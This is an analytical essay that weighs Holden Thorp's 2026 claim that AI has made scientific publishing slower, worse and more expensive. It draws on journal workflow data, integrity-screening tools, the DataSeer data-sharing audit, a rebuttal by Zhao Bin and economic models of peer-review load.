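# Has AI made scientific publishing slower, worse and more expensive? Holden Thorp's claim and the evidence

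## How a journal handles a paper and where AI enters

In July 2026 Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, published an editorial titled "AI in scientific publishing: Slower, worse, and more expensive". He argued that AI has increased the amount of human checking that credible publishing needs.

Scientific journals select, check and publish research papers. Much of the checking happens in peer review, in which other researchers, usually unpaid, assess a manuscript before the journal decides on it. Heavy workloads have changed peer review before. Zhang, LaBerge and colleagues (2026), in *Editorial and peer review dynamics at elite general science journals*, recount that *Science*, which began in 1880, turned to outside reviewers only in the 1950s, after its editors complained about doing hundreds of technical reviews themselves. In 1985 the journal added a board of outside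 advisers to help editors decide which papers deserved a full review. The newest strain comes largely from large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can write, summarise and assess documents. Journals also use other kinds of AI, such as software that compares images.

### One manuscript, step by step

By the time a university laboratory submits a biology paper to a journal, a grant or the university has paid for the research and the authors' time. The authors may first post a preprint, a public version that no reviewer has yet assessed. They have often used AI on the text by then. In a *Nature* survey of 5,000 academics, cited in Gavi's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?*, 28% said they had used AI to edit their papers, and about 8% had used it to write a first draft, translate a paper or summarise other articles for their own. Cheap language editing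 helps people who write in a second language and may otherwise face bias from reviewers, as Frangou, Volpe and Fiorillo argued in *AI in scientific writing and publishing* (2025). The same software can also produce references to works that do not exist.

Journal staff first check the submitted file. At PLOS ONE, a very large open-access journal, they look for details of ethical oversight and study conduct before an academic editor takes the paper on, which saves volunteers from doing it. Screening software now does much of this first check, flagging possible faults such as copied text, altered images or missing data. Staff at Rockefeller University Press began looking for doctored images more than 20 years ago by changing the brightness and contrast in Photoshop. The press's director, Susan King, explained in Rockefeller University's *How AI Is Reshaping Scientific Publishing* that AI now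 lets them compare a manuscript's images with those in preprints and other publishers' articles.

Many publishers pool this work through the Integrity Hub, a shared service of their trade association, STM. According to STM (2026), more than 50 publishers use the hub, which screens 200,000 papers a month with 20 tools. It intercepts about 1,000 of them, or one in 200, on suspicion that they came from paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated papers. That count excludes alerts that staff read and dismissed, which also take time.

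The open-access publisher MDPI screens every manuscript it receives, about 2,000 a day, with a system it built itself, according to ALPSP's *MDPI rolls out AI-powered ethics checks across all submissions* (2026). The system looks for problems such as fake references and odd citation patterns, and includes an AI-text detector, software that estimates how much of a text an LLM wrote. Editors or integrity staff review each flagged case before anyone acts on it. This is part of human oversight, the work people do to check, interpret and act on the output of authors and AI tools. The publisher pays for both the software and the staff, two costs that Thorp described in his newsletter post *Hating and loving AI in 2026*.

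Then an editor reads the paper and decides whether it goes any further. Rejecting a manuscript without sending it to reviewers is called a desk rejection. *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions* (Skipper, 2021), by *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, explains that the journal's in-house editors weigh novelty and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. At *Science*, members of the outside board also help the editors by scoring a paper from 1 to 10 and suggesting reviewers. Zhang and colleagues obtained *Science*'s records for 2015 to 2020. Of every 100 manuscripts, editors rejected 28 at once and sent about 70 to the board. The editors sent 17 to reviewers and accepted six. Manuscripts that the board scored 8 or higher went to peer review 82% of the time, compared with 5% for those scored 5 or lower.

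Software can assist with triage by summarising a manuscript or estimating how well it fits the journal's scope. Frangou and colleagues warn that a program trained on past publications may favour the topics and institutions that journals already favour. At *Science*, authors at the most prestigious institutions had 11.6% of their papers accepted, against 3.4% at the least prestigious. Zhang's team could not tell how much of that gap reflected better papers and how much reflected prestige. A triage program trained on those decisions would learn any preference for prestige along with the preference for better papers.

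Peer review starts with a search for willing reviewers. Editors at *Nature* typically want two or three per paper. In 2022, editors at one journal in Cambridge University Press' *Journal-level metrics* invited an average of 13 researchers for each paper they sent out and received three reviews. Those who agree work to a deadline, which is ten days in PLOS ONE's *Guidelines for Reviewers*. The journal normally pays them nothing, so they review on their employers' time or their own. AI tools help editors find reviewers by matching a manuscript to researchers who have published on the same subject. Reviewers can also have an LLM do the review for them. The result is an AI review, an assessment that an AI system wrote wholly or mostly. MDPI now scans reviewers' reports for signs of this.

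If the reports are encouraging, the editor usually invites the authors to revise and resubmit the paper. Several rounds are common at the *Nature* journals, and each takes more of the authors', reviewers' and editor's time. The flow chart in PLOS's *Manuscript process* shows staff repeating their technical check on each revised version.

*Science* runs its AI image check at this stage. A program called Proofig flags duplicated, distorted or spliced images in the revised paper, and the paper's editor decides whether each finding is a problem, according to University of Rhode Island's *Science Journals to Investigate Image Fraud with AI Tools*. The timing of a check largely determines how much work it creates for editors. Fewer than one in five *Science* submissions reach reviewers, so editors there read image reports on only a small share of submissions, while MDPI has to deal with flags from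 everything that comes in. But when the check runs late, reviewers may already have spent hours on a paper with a doctored figure.

After the last revision, the journal runs final checks, accepts the paper, puts it through production and publishes it online. At *Proceedings B*, the median time from final decision to publication was 32 days in 2025, according to *Publishing times* from the Royal Society, which publishes the journal. Publishers also investigate papers after publication, sometimes with "sleuths", outsiders who search the literature for faults, as STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026) describes.

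Most of the money comes in at this end of the process. Library subscriptions pay for some articles and charges to authors pay for others. Cambridge University Press' *Journal publishing statistics* tracks this split for each journal. Authors who can choose between the two do so after the journal has accepted the paper, and the editors handling manuscripts do not know which they chose, according to *Demystifying the editorial process*, from the publisher Springer Nature. A rejected paper therefore brings in no author charge, however much work staff and reviewers have put into it.

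### Professional editors and volunteer academics

*Science* and *Nature* employ full-time editors and reject nearly all submissions. PLOS ONE's editors, by contrast, are active researchers who volunteer. The journal's *The Academic Editor Role* asks each of them to take on one or two new manuscripts a month and handle them from first assessment to final decision. They have four days to judge whether a paper is fit for review and another four to decide once the reviews are in. They should judge technical rigour and disregard novelty and likely impact.

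This takes many people. PLOS ONE published 18,300 papers in 2025 and accepted 26% of the manuscripts it decided on, according to PLOS's *Publication metrics*, which implies about 70,000 decisions. If each editor handled one or two manuscripts a month, the journal would need 3,000 to 6,000 editors, or fewer if staff reject some papers first.

Extra checking therefore affects journals differently. At *Science* it adds to the payroll, which the editor-in-chief can see. At a journal like PLOS ONE, staff do some of it, but volunteers do the rest, and their hours aren't budgeted. If those volunteers tire and decline more invitations, the journal gets slower before it gets more expensive. The workload also depends on a journal's criteria. LLMs make it easy to write papers that are fluent and competent but minor. An editor at *Science* can reject such a paper in minutes because it is minor, while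 PLOS ONE's editors have to establish whether it is sound, which takes far longer.

A journal can be selective without relying on staff editors. *Science Advances*, an open-access journal from the publisher of *Science*, relies on academic editors, but Zhang and colleagues found that it sent only about a quarter of its submissions to review and accepted 10.5%.

### What "slower" can mean

Journals measure turnaround time from submission to different points, usually first decision, acceptance or publication. At PLOS ONE the median paper in 2025 waited 32 days for a first decision, while the median published paper took 209 days to appear. The longer figure includes the weeks authors spend revising, so it can grow even if the journal gets no slower.

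"First decision" has more than one meaning. Cambridge University Press defines it as the point when an editor either rejects a paper or sends it to review, and SpringerOpen's *Your guide to Journal Metrics* defines it in much the same way. Under this definition, peer review could take twice as long without changing the published figure. Cambridge also starts counting only when the author has approved the paper for editorial consideration. Some journals do their technical checks before then, so the figure would not include time spent on new integrity checks at that stage.

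Desk rejections cause a larger distortion. Suppose a journal's submissions double in a year, its editors respond by rejecting more papers and doing it faster, and reviewers become harder to find. The figures below are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 100 | 200 |
| Desk rejections | 60, after 10 days each | 160, after 5 days each |
| First decisions after peer review | 40, after 80 days each | 40, after 110 days each |
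| Mean time to first decision, all papers | 38 days | 26 days |
| Median time to first decision, all papers | 10 days | 5 days |
| Acceptances | 20, after 200 days each | 20, after 260 days each |

The journal could truthfully advertise faster decisions even though every author whose paper it accepted waited two months longer than the year before. The median is the worse guide of the two, because once editors desk-reject more than half of submissions, the paper with the median decision time is a desk rejection. The median would then stay at five days even if peer review took a year.

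AGU's *Journal statistics* (2026) gives two median times to first decision for the journals of the American Geophysical Union, one for all manuscripts and one for those sent to reviewers. At the selective *AGU Advances*, these were 8 and 72.5 days in the third quarter of 2026. At *JGR: Planets*, a specialist journal, both were 61 days. *Science* had medians of 8 days overall and 64 days for reviewed manuscripts in 2025, according to Manusights, a company that sells manuscript checks and relays the journal's own figures. Testing Thorp's claim that AI has made publishing slower requires the median for reviewed manuscripts or the time to acceptance.

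Publication times for a given year can also mislead because they partly reflect papers submitted the year before. The median *Proceedings B* paper took 217 days to reach publication in 2025, so a typical paper published that June had been submitted the previous November. Some journals have also changed the point at which they publish. *eLife* publishes a paper together with its reviews as a "reviewed preprint", which took a median of 96 days in 2025, according to Rodgers and Pattinson, who work for the journal. That is quick, but publishing a reviewed preprint is not equivalent to accepting a paper at other journals.

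A longer wait would not be enough to implicate AI. eLife attributes its growing difficulty in recruiting reviewers to the yearly rise in published work, whatever the cause of that rise. Thorp's claim is causal, so testing it requires some estimate of how long papers would have taken without LLMs.

### What "worse" and "more expensive" can mean

"Worse" could describe the manuscripts that journals receive, the reviews of them or the papers that journals publish, and these can change in different directions. If submissions get worse but journals catch the bad ones, published papers stay as good as before, but publishing becomes slower and more expensive. If journals miss them, readers get the bad papers, and costs may not rise at all. Published papers are the easiest to study because submissions and reviews are mostly confidential, but they have already passed the journal's checks, so they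 understate the problems editors deal with. Results also depend on what is measured. A count of invented references measures faults, but the share of text written by an LLM measures only how much the tool was used, which may not make a paper worse.

Whether AI saves a journal money can depend on whether cost is measured per submission or per published paper. Suppose a check costs $10 per submission in licences and staff time. *Science* accepted 5.3% of submissions in 2025, according to figures relayed by Manusights, so it handles about 19 manuscripts for each one it publishes, and the check adds roughly $190 to the cost of a published paper. At PLOS ONE's 26% acceptance rate, it adds about $38. If better software cut the cost to $7 per submission while submissions to *Science* doubled and the number of papers it published stayed the same, the check would be 30% cheaper per submission, but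 its cost per published paper would rise to about $265.

Neither sum includes the reviewers' time. The nearest measures of it are the number of reviews each researcher writes, the time each review takes and the number of invitations an editor must send to get one. A journal can spend less by checking papers less at the start and leaving reviewers to find the faults, or it can spend more on editors who reject papers early, which leaves reviewers with less work.

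## What Thorp argued and what an editor's testimony can show

Holden Thorp, a chemist, was chancellor of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill from 2008 to 2013 and then provost of Washington University, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *H. Holden Thorp, PhD*. He took over *Science* and its sister journals in October 2019. His argument about AI draws as much on his earlier jobs, which involved buying software for other people to use, as on his work as an editor.

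His editorial on AI in scientific publishing appeared on 16 July 2026. The account of it here rests on reports of the editorial and on Thorp's other writing. Put as a chain of premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. Journals receive more manuscripts than they used to.
2. More of those manuscripts contain errors that AI introduced, such as invented references.
3. Screening tools flag some of the errors and miss others.
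4. A person has to interpret each flag before the journal can act on it.
5. Credible publishing therefore takes more time and money, and the errors that everyone misses make the literature worse.

Extra checking makes publishing more expensive overall only if it costs more than AI saves elsewhere, for instance in finding reviewers or correcting authors' English. Having a person check each flag is also partly a choice, since a publisher could let software reject manuscripts automatically. That would be cheap but would turn away some honest authors. The cost of human checking depends heavily on how many flags are false alarms.

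Submissions have risen in publishing generally. *Is Growth Always Good News* (2026), a post on The Scholarly Kitchen, reports that editors' decisions on submissions grew 43% between 2022 and 2025 and desk rejections grew 72%. It suggests that low-effort papers written with AI may explain part of the surge, but it could not separate them from other causes.

Submissions to *Science* itself appear to have risen much less. The University of Vermont's Science and Humanity Lab counted 68,047 manuscripts received from 2015 to 2019, or about 13,600 a year. Manusights' *Science acceptance rate* gives a figure of 15,088 for 2025, 11% more than the earlier average. If the two counts cover the same kinds of manuscript, volume can explain only a modest increase in the journal's workload. Most of any larger increase would have to come from more work per manuscript.

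### What Thorp wrote in January

Thorp had made some of these points six months earlier in "Resisting AI slop", the first *Science* editorial of 2026. ("AI slop" is low-grade material produced in bulk with AI.) Phelan summarised it in *First Editorial of 2026* for the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which publishes the journal. The editorial was more hopeful than July's title. Thorp wrote that AI would let scientists do more if they picked the right uses for it, and that his own journals already used some AI tools. These helped to catch errors and missing elements, but running them and evaluating their output took "more human effort, not less".

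He also argued that a small family of journals was less susceptible to slop because it could put more human effort into each paper, though he conceded that no system catches everything. Selective journals may be letting some AI text through. A commenter on Thorp's newsletter described finding one or two obviously LLM-written sentences in otherwise good papers in *Cell* and *Nature*, but admitted to having no proof.

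Thorp's newsletter essay "Hating and loving AI in 2026" seems to date from the same week as the January editorial, since he mentions a just-published column about AI at *Science* in 2026. He wrote that he knew the tools were not saving money because he was the one who had to ask for the funds. Besides the licences and the staff time spent on reports, he counted the cost of dealing with the problems that turn up. For example, an editor who learns that a figure contains a duplicated image has to write to the authors, judge their explanation and perhaps ask for the original data.

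In the same passage, Thorp said the tools were making his journals' papers better. He meant the papers *Science* publishes after its checks. The "worse" in July's title referred to the literature as a whole, where he saw AI summaries misleading readers, bad AI images and text appearing in papers, and incomplete AI reviews letting faults through. Both can be true, and someone who reads only *Science* might notice only the improvement.

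At least one online account of the July editorial dates some of these January remarks to July. In January Thorp was mostly describing tools that his journals had chosen to run. In July he made a broader claim about AI's effect on publishing, and the January remarks support only part of it. Neither Phelan's summary nor the newsletter essay mentions turnaround time, so they offer no evidence that AI has made publishing slower.

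### The DataSeer project

The best-documented example in Thorp's case is *Science*'s work with DataSeer, a company whose software checks whether papers' authors shared their data and computer code. *Science* requires authors to share all of both, with exceptions for reasons such as security and personal privacy, but it did not know how many complied. It gave DataSeer the text of 2,680 research papers it had published between 2021 and 2024. The software searched them for links to public repositories, the identifying numbers repositories assign, and supplementary files with words like "dataset" in their names.

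It found that 69% of the papers shared data, which Thorp called encouraging in his January editorial. *Leveraging metrics to drive data sharing at the Science journals* (2025), the dataset behind a blog post by Vinson and Kmec, shows that authors had put data in a proper repository for 56% of the papers and had shared code for 41% of the papers that involved writing it.

Reviewers for PREreview, a service that organises open reviews of research, then examined the dataset. They reproduced the 69% but objected to how *Science* had presented it. The dataset's summary included the 6% of papers that neither generated nor shared data, but omitted the 679 papers, a quarter of the total, whose authors had generated data and shared none of it. Some of these papers may have had a valid exemption, and the software may have misread others. Even so, the check suggests that human editors and reviewers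 had let through hundreds of papers that fell short of the journal's own policy.

The reviewers also found signs that the software was inconsistent. It classified about 75% of papers from 2021 and 78% from 2022 as having generated data, but 96% from 2023 and 97% from 2024. Scientists are unlikely to have changed their habits that abruptly, so the reviewers suspected a change in the software. Nobody had published a comparison of its labels with those of human readers. An editor who relied on the labels might have concluded that far more *Science* authors were producing data in 2023 than in 2022, which supports Thorp's premise that people have to interpret what the tools produce.

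The dataset also allows a rough test of Thorp's claim that more human effort per paper protects quality. At PLOS, whose largest journal accepts about a quarter of its manuscripts, 74% of papers shared data, slightly more than at *Science*. *Science* did much better on repository use, at 56% against 26%. The PLOS papers came from a longer span of years, and nobody had checked that the two sets of labels were equivalent, so small differences mean little. The large gap in repository use remained when the reviewers restricted PLOS to the same years.

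A second DataSeer pilot dealt with the reporting checklist that *Science* and three of its sister journals have required for life-science papers since 2019. Authors use it to describe their materials, study design and analysis, and many found it slow and confusing. DataSeer's software filled in the checklist, with some help from people, and the authors confirmed or corrected the entries. STM's *Driving data sharing at the Science family journals* reports that these checklists were much more thorough than the ones authors had completed alone.

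But the pilot took too much human work to run on large numbers of papers. *Science* and DataSeer planned a fully automated version, which they expected to finish in about six months, and intended to use it on every life-science paper at the revision stage in all four journals. It would then have been ready around the middle of 2026, about when Thorp published the July editorial. If it works, AI will improve the checking and save authors time, with little extra labour at the journal.

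Whether AI added work here depends on what the journal did before. Suppose, using invented figures, that a person needs 20 minutes to check one paper for shared data, but only two minutes to review a report produced by software. Checking 2,680 papers would take about 890 hours by hand and about 90 with the software. The software would therefore save about 800 hours at a journal that already checked by hand, but add about 90 at one that had never checked. *Science* had no data on compliance before the project, so it was like the second journal and would see only an increase in spending.

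Thorp's "more human effort, not less" is therefore accurate about his own staff, but it doesn't mean that AI is an inefficient way to check papers, because *Science* was paying for a higher standard. The project also provides little evidence about errors that AI introduces into manuscripts, since authors were leaving out their data long before they could write with LLMs.

### The comparison with earlier technologies

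Thorp expects the extra costs to last, mainly because of his experience with earlier technologies. He lists eight that he helped introduce over 30 years as a teacher or administrator, including laptops in classrooms, large open online courses, accounting and personnel systems, electronic health records and the move of journals online. Each time, he recalls, salespeople told him he could do more and would save money by needing fewer people. They were "half-right". He could do more, but he spent a great deal on the systems and needed extra staff to maintain them and use their new capabilities.

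Thorp's most expensive example is electronic health records. Hospitals use systems such as Epic to store patients' notes, prescriptions and bills. He says that Epic and Workday, a personnel and accounting system, can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the number of jobs in health-care administration has only grown.

He cites no studies for this, and the growth in jobs is weak evidence without a comparison. Administrative employment could also have grown because hospitals treated more patients or because insurers demanded more paperwork. A proper test would compare the labour needed per patient in hospitals that adopted the systems and in similar hospitals that hadn't yet. It would also separate the staff who keep the software running from those who use it to do something new. Hiring analysts to search records for dangerous drug combinations raises a hospital's costs, but it also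 provides a new service.

The move of journals online fits his conclusion less well. Thorp recalls that people expected it to eliminate journals, and that it instead made commercial publishers bigger and more profitable. But those profits may well have grown because online publishing saved publishers money that they then kept. In that case, the salespeople were right about the savings, but the universities didn't receive them. If AI followed the same course, publishers' costs could fall without reducing what universities pay.

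There is better evidence that online publishing increased the amount of material to check. In 1994 an average report in *Science* had about 10 figure panels (individual graphs or images within a figure). By 2024 it had more than 80, including those in supplements, according to Vanderbilt School of Medicine's *The Rising Bar for High-impact Papers* (2024). Printed journals have a limited number of pages, and the web removed that limit. Online-only supplements account for part of the early jump. Research methods also changed over those 30 years, so the whole increase can't be credited to the web. Still, adding a panel came to cost the publisher almost nothing, while authors still had to spend time making it and reviewers still had to spend time reading it. LLMs have a similar effect on text, since they make a paragraph much less work to write but don't reduce the work of verifying it by as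 much.

Photoshop, which Thorp lists without discussing, may be the closest parallel to AI. It let scientists make their own figures more easily and cheaply, but it also let them doctor images. Journals had to catch the doctored images at their publishers' expense. At Rockefeller University Press, for example, journal staff used Photoshop itself to find them.

That parallel also shows a weakness in the comparison with Epic and Workday. A university chooses to buy an accounting system and can compare the result with its old way of working. LLMs reach a journal through its authors and reviewers, so its editors would have to deal with invented references even if they refused to buy any AI product. The history of disappointing software purchases is relevant to screening tools, which journals choose, but it can't be used to predict how much trouble submissions will cause.

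LLMs also differ from the earlier systems in a way that weakens Thorp's argument. Epic and Workday mostly store and move information that people then have to read, whereas an LLM can read it. If software could judge reliably whether a flagged image was a real duplication or a harmless repeat of a control experiment, a person would no longer need to look at every flag, and the argument would lose its fourth premise. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI can do this well enough, because the record of online courses is not evidence either way.

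When enthusiasts tell Thorp that this time is different, he answers that he is "conditioned never to believe" it, and that he will remain sceptical that AI will make knowledge work cheaper until he sees hard evidence. That is a sensible starting assumption for someone who has to approve purchases, but his argument is limited because he lists only technologies that disappointed him. Other technologies have reduced journals' work. For example, few journals still employ anyone to post paper manuscripts to reviewers around the world.

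A similar dispute arose in *How AI could slow scientific progress*, an online discussion of a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. One commenter complained that the essay considered only AI much like the LLMs of July 2025, while the AI leaders it was answering had made predictions about very different future systems. The same complaint applies to Thorp's forecast, but not to his report of the problems AI has caused so far.

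### A reply from Fudan University

The July editorial drew a detailed reply eight days later from Zhao Bin of Fudan University in Shanghai. Zhao had posted it on the Chinese messaging service WeChat, and the news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) republished it as *AI在科学出版中并非更慢更差更贵* (2026), which means "AI in scientific publishing is not slower, worse or more expensive". He accepts that AI fabrications, false references and a heavier checking load are real, but disputes what caused them, how long they will last and who should complain.

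Zhao's main objection is that Thorp treats early problems as permanent. The early internet was full of spam, readers doubted Wikipedia, and scientists once dismissed preprint servers as not really publishing, yet all three improved. These examples show that early problems can be temporary, but not that AI's will be. Better AI may not reduce the checking editors have to do, either. Zhao counts it as progress that AI text is becoming harder to recognise. That is progress for authors, but editors lose a clue that used to expose careless papers and have to examine the content instead.

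Zhao also blames "publish or perish", the pressure on researchers whose careers depend on how many papers they produce. He thinks misconduct was common enough before AI, which has merely made cheating easier. He is surely right that the pressure matters, because a researcher who gained nothing from a weak paper would have little reason to generate one. But the pressure is decades old, so it can't by itself explain a recent increase in errors; AI has added to its effect. Zhao's point matters most for choosing a remedy, because a university that stopped counting papers might reduce the load on journals more than another screening tool would.

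Zhao accuses Thorp of a double standard for counting the extra work of checking papers while ignoring the labour that AI saves in drug development and other research. Those savings must be counted in a verdict on AI in science as a whole. Thorp's title is about publishing, however, and the gains and losses fall on different people. A laboratory that saves a month of work by using an LLM does not save the journal any work in checking the paper.

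One of Zhao's arguments supports Thorp's claim. Zhao writes that AI-text detectors are very inaccurate and that OpenAI withdrew its own in July 2023, so a checking process that depends on them has no sound basis. If so, journals have to rely on people to do the checking, which Thorp said was making publishing more expensive.

The two men agree more about practice than the tone of the reply suggests. Zhao wants AI to do the rough screening while people judge originality and ethics. *Science* already uses software to check revised papers and has its editors interpret the findings. The two still disagree about whether this arrangement will save labour, and neither offers figures.

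### How much weight Thorp's word can bear

Zhao's most personal objection is that Thorp speaks for the established journals. Zhao argues that *Science* was slow and expensive before AI arrived, because it charges high fees and can take months or longer to review a paper. He thinks Thorp should worry about students, supervisors and the public instead of the costs of editing.

Thorp has an interest in the outcome. If AI degrades the rest of the literature, a journal that sells human judgement becomes more valuable, and he has said nearly as much himself. According to the subtitle of his January essay, human-curated science is becoming more important, and he ended the essay by promising papers on which he and his colleagues would "stake our human selves". He also has to persuade AAAS to fund the checks, which gives him a reason to stress how much work they involve. These interests don't make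 his statements false, but they do affect which facts he is likely to mention, and he would be less likely to mention a few hours saved somewhere in the editorial office. On the other hand, he says openly that the tools improve his papers, which someone just campaigning against AI would have little reason to volunteer.

Thorp's position also lets him see things that outsiders can't. Zhang and colleagues point out that journals keep most of their editorial proceedings confidential, which has limited outside attempts to study them. Thorp knows what the licences cost and sees the requests for staff. There is little reason to doubt him when he says that *Science* spends more on AI tools, and on people to handle the tools' reports, than it did before it had the tools.

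It is less clear how far that experience applies elsewhere. *Science* has professional editors and accepted only about 800 papers in 2025, so its staff can examine each of those closely. That is harder to do at a journal with volunteer editors and a higher acceptance rate. Thorp also oversees *Science Advances*, which is a little closer to that kind of journal because it relies on academic editors. It received 35,831 submissions in 2025 and accepted 8.8% of them, according to Manusights' *Science Advances acceptance rate*. Separate figures for its checking costs would be more useful to other publishers than his remarks about the *Science* journals as a group.

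Neither the essay nor Phelan's summary of the January editorial gives a cost per paper, and Zhao's reply quotes no such figure from the July editorial. None of the three gives the hours staff spend on each flagged manuscript or the share of flags that are false. Without these numbers, "more expensive" could mean a few dollars per published paper or several hundred.

Because *Science* released data on each paper in the DataSeer project, outside reviewers could confirm the 69% and find the 679 papers that the summary had left out. A published yearly record of licence fees and staff hours per manuscript would let them check Thorp's claims about cost in the same way.

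## Why cheaper writing can make checking slower and dearer

LLMs save work mostly for authors, so journals could receive more papers than their reviewers can handle, or editors could lose the clues they used to sort papers quickly. The software that journals buy to cope could also produce more false alarms than staff can check. These problems depend on different assumptions, and a journal could have one without the others.

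### More papers than a journal can assess

*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* rose 42% after ChatGPT's release. Suppose a journal that receives 100 papers a month, and can assess only that many, has the same increase. If it changes nothing, its backlog grows by 42 papers a month. After a year, 504 papers are waiting, and a new one waits about five months to be assessed. The wait keeps growing even if submissions stay at 142 a month.

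In practice the journal would add capacity or reject more papers at the desk. Desk rejections are quick but still take time. Say a full assessment takes ten hours of everyone's combined work, a desk rejection takes one, and the journal has 1,000 hours a month. To get through 142 papers, it must desk-reject 47 and assess 95. That is five fewer assessments than before the surge, because the desk rejections take 47 hours. If each desk rejection took three hours, the journal could assess only 82 papers. Its turnaround time might not change, but authors would be harmed when it desk-rejected papers that it would have sent to review a year earlier.

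Preprint servers face the same choice. arXiv, which hosts preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science, requires some new submitters to be endorsed by an established author. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) reports that arXiv expanded its endorsement requirements in late 2025 and January 2026, after a surge of nonscientific submissions overburdened its staff.

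Rejecting a paper may only move the work of reviewing it to another journal. *The Price of Submission* (Fourie, 2026) models economics journals that charge authors to submit. Rejected manuscripts move down the journal rankings, so a fee reduces the total demand for reviewers only if authors give up, try fewer journals or switch to ones that ask for fewer reports. The same should be true of stricter desk rejection. When a paper is reviewed again, the new reviewers usually can't see the old reports and repeat much of the work, as Hansen argues in *Symbolic scarcity and epistemic waste* (2026).

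The bottleneck argument depends on AI adding papers without adding reviewers. Ordinary growth in science adds both, since new researchers also review. In *Science Utopia?* (2026), a simulation of academic research built on LLMs, growth in the number of researchers raised yearly submissions to 364 by the tenth year, against 193 without growth, but each active reviewer still wrote only about two reviews. An LLM lets the same people write more papers, which adds to their reviewing work unless they also review faster. Resubmission makes this worse. With both population growth and resubmission, the simulated journals received 867 papers in the tenth year, 61% of which had been submitted before.

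*A scoping review of simulation models of peer review* describes one model in which journal quality rose with the number of submissions, presumably because editors had more to choose from, until the system reached saturation. After that, more submissions lowered quality.

A journal could refute the bottleneck explanation with its own records. If its submissions rose sharply and it still decided on reviewed papers as fast as before, without more staff, reviewers or desk rejections, volume was not slowing it down. A longer queue could also come from the older shortage of reviewers. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites figures showing that the share of invitations that led to a review at six ecology and evolution journals fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

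### Polish as a lost signal

Editors can't read every submission closely, so they rely partly on clues such as clear prose. Clear prose used to take effort, and an author who took care over the writing had perhaps taken care over the experiments too. Now that an LLM can polish any draft in seconds, clear prose is a much weaker sign of careful research.

Suppose an editor receives 100 papers, of which 30 are sound. Of the sound papers, 80% are well written, as are 20% of the unsound ones. The editor skims every paper for five minutes, rejects the 62 badly written ones and reads the other 38 carefully for half an hour each. That takes about 27 hours, and 24 of the 38 papers are sound. If every author then uses an LLM and all 100 papers are well written, skimming for style is useless, and reading them all carefully takes 50 hours. The editor's work nearly doubles, although the journal receives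 no more papers and the research is no worse.

The old method rejected six sound papers for bad writing, and some of their authors were probably working in a second language. These papers now get a proper reading.

In *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), a panel discussion among editors, Xie said that conscientious authors were using AI to improve their presentation. This made their papers harder to reject at the first screening, so more of them went to associate editors. If those papers were good, sending them on was the right decision, and the extra work came from rejecting fewer good papers by mistake.

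The argument holds only if polished prose was a useful clue to a paper's quality before LLMs, and if careless authors use LLMs about as readily as careful ones. Early studies of manuscripts suggest that the link between prose and quality has weakened. The argument also depends on editors having no other clue that is just as quick to use. An editor who stops trusting prose may rely more on the authors' institutions, which takes no extra time but favours authors at prestigious ones.

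Achim, an economist at the University of York, works out the consequences for a different signal, a paper's "scope", roughly how much it attempts. In his model, researchers know how good their work is and the editor doesn't. The editor would like to give the best work the deepest review, and so offers deeper review to papers with more scope. This sorts researchers correctly only as long as:

*a weak researcher's gain from deeper review ≤ the extra cost of writing the bigger paper*

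Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weak researcher would gain 10 from writing an ambitious paper instead of a modest one, but the extra effort would amount to 12. She writes the modest paper. If AI cuts the extra effort to 3, she writes the ambitious one. The editor can respond by demanding more scope, which gives reviewers more to read, or by making the reviews more alike, which gives strong work less scrutiny than it deserves and weak work more.

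Achim proves that keeping a fixed gap between the two would eventually take more reviewer time than any finite supply. Beyond some level of technology, making papers easier to produce never increases the knowledge that reviewers verify and may reduce it, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. Reviewers in the model volunteer fewer hours when each hour does less good, which deepens the loss.

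These effects arise in the model because the editor can't see quality directly. If the editor could, easier writing would leave the amount of verified knowledge the same or increase it. A flood of submissions isn't the cause, since the model has a fixed number of researchers. Achim also assumes that AI doesn't make reviewing any easier. He shows that faster verification or better information before review would increase the amount of knowledge verified, so a program that reliably checked calculations would counteract these effects.

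A journal could test whether its editors have lost a useful signal by comparing their first impressions of papers with reviewers' later verdicts. If first impressions predict those verdicts as well as they did before LLMs, and editors form them as quickly, the editors have not lost a useful signal. The journal would have to send a random sample of the papers editors disliked to review, because otherwise it would not learn whether those papers were good.

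### How authors' choices feed back into review

Authors also sort papers by deciding where to send them. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) models this with one elite journal and a "mega-journal" that takes everything else. Each author has one manuscript and decides whether to submit it to the elite journal.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
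| θ | The manuscript's true quality |
| X | The author's own estimate of θ, with random error of size σ<sub>X</sub> |
| Y | The reviewers' score, which is θ with random error of size σ<sub>Y</sub> |
| v | The reward for publishing in the elite journal |
| c | The cost of trying, including the delay |
| k | The share of all manuscripts that the elite journal can publish |
| L | The share of authors who submit, and so the load on reviewers |

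Two conditions determine the outcome. First, an author whose chance of acceptance is a submits if a times the reward v is at least the cost c. The least confident author who submits therefore has a chance of exactly c/v, which is 20% if the reward is five times the cost. Second, the journal sets its threshold for Y so that it accepts just enough papers to fill its pages, which means the values of a for everyone who submits must add up to k.

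Anything that makes submitting a paper more worthwhile increases the reviewing load. Bergstrom and Gross mostly discuss the growing career rewards of elite publication, which raise v. But only the ratio of v to c matters, so a fall in c has the same effect, as Bergstrom and Gross showed in *Will anyone review this paper?* (2025), an earlier version of the paper. Less accurate reviewing also increases the load, because decisions then depend more on chance, which gives people with weak papers more reason to submit them.

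With the paper's illustrative values (k is 20%, v is five times c, and both kinds of error are as large as the spread in true quality), the two conditions imply that about 55% of authors submit. That share rises to about 74% if c halves, about 66% if the reviewers' error doubles instead, and about 90% if both happen.

The last case matters because one change can cause the other. When submissions rise, editors have to ask their best reviewers to do more or turn to less accurate ones. Reviews become less reliable, so more authors submit weak papers in the hope of acceptance, and the load rises again. Bergstrom and Gross think it unlikely that this would continue until everyone submitted everything. But the loop would still slow recovery from a temporary surge, because reviews would remain less reliable afterward and keep attracting weak papers.

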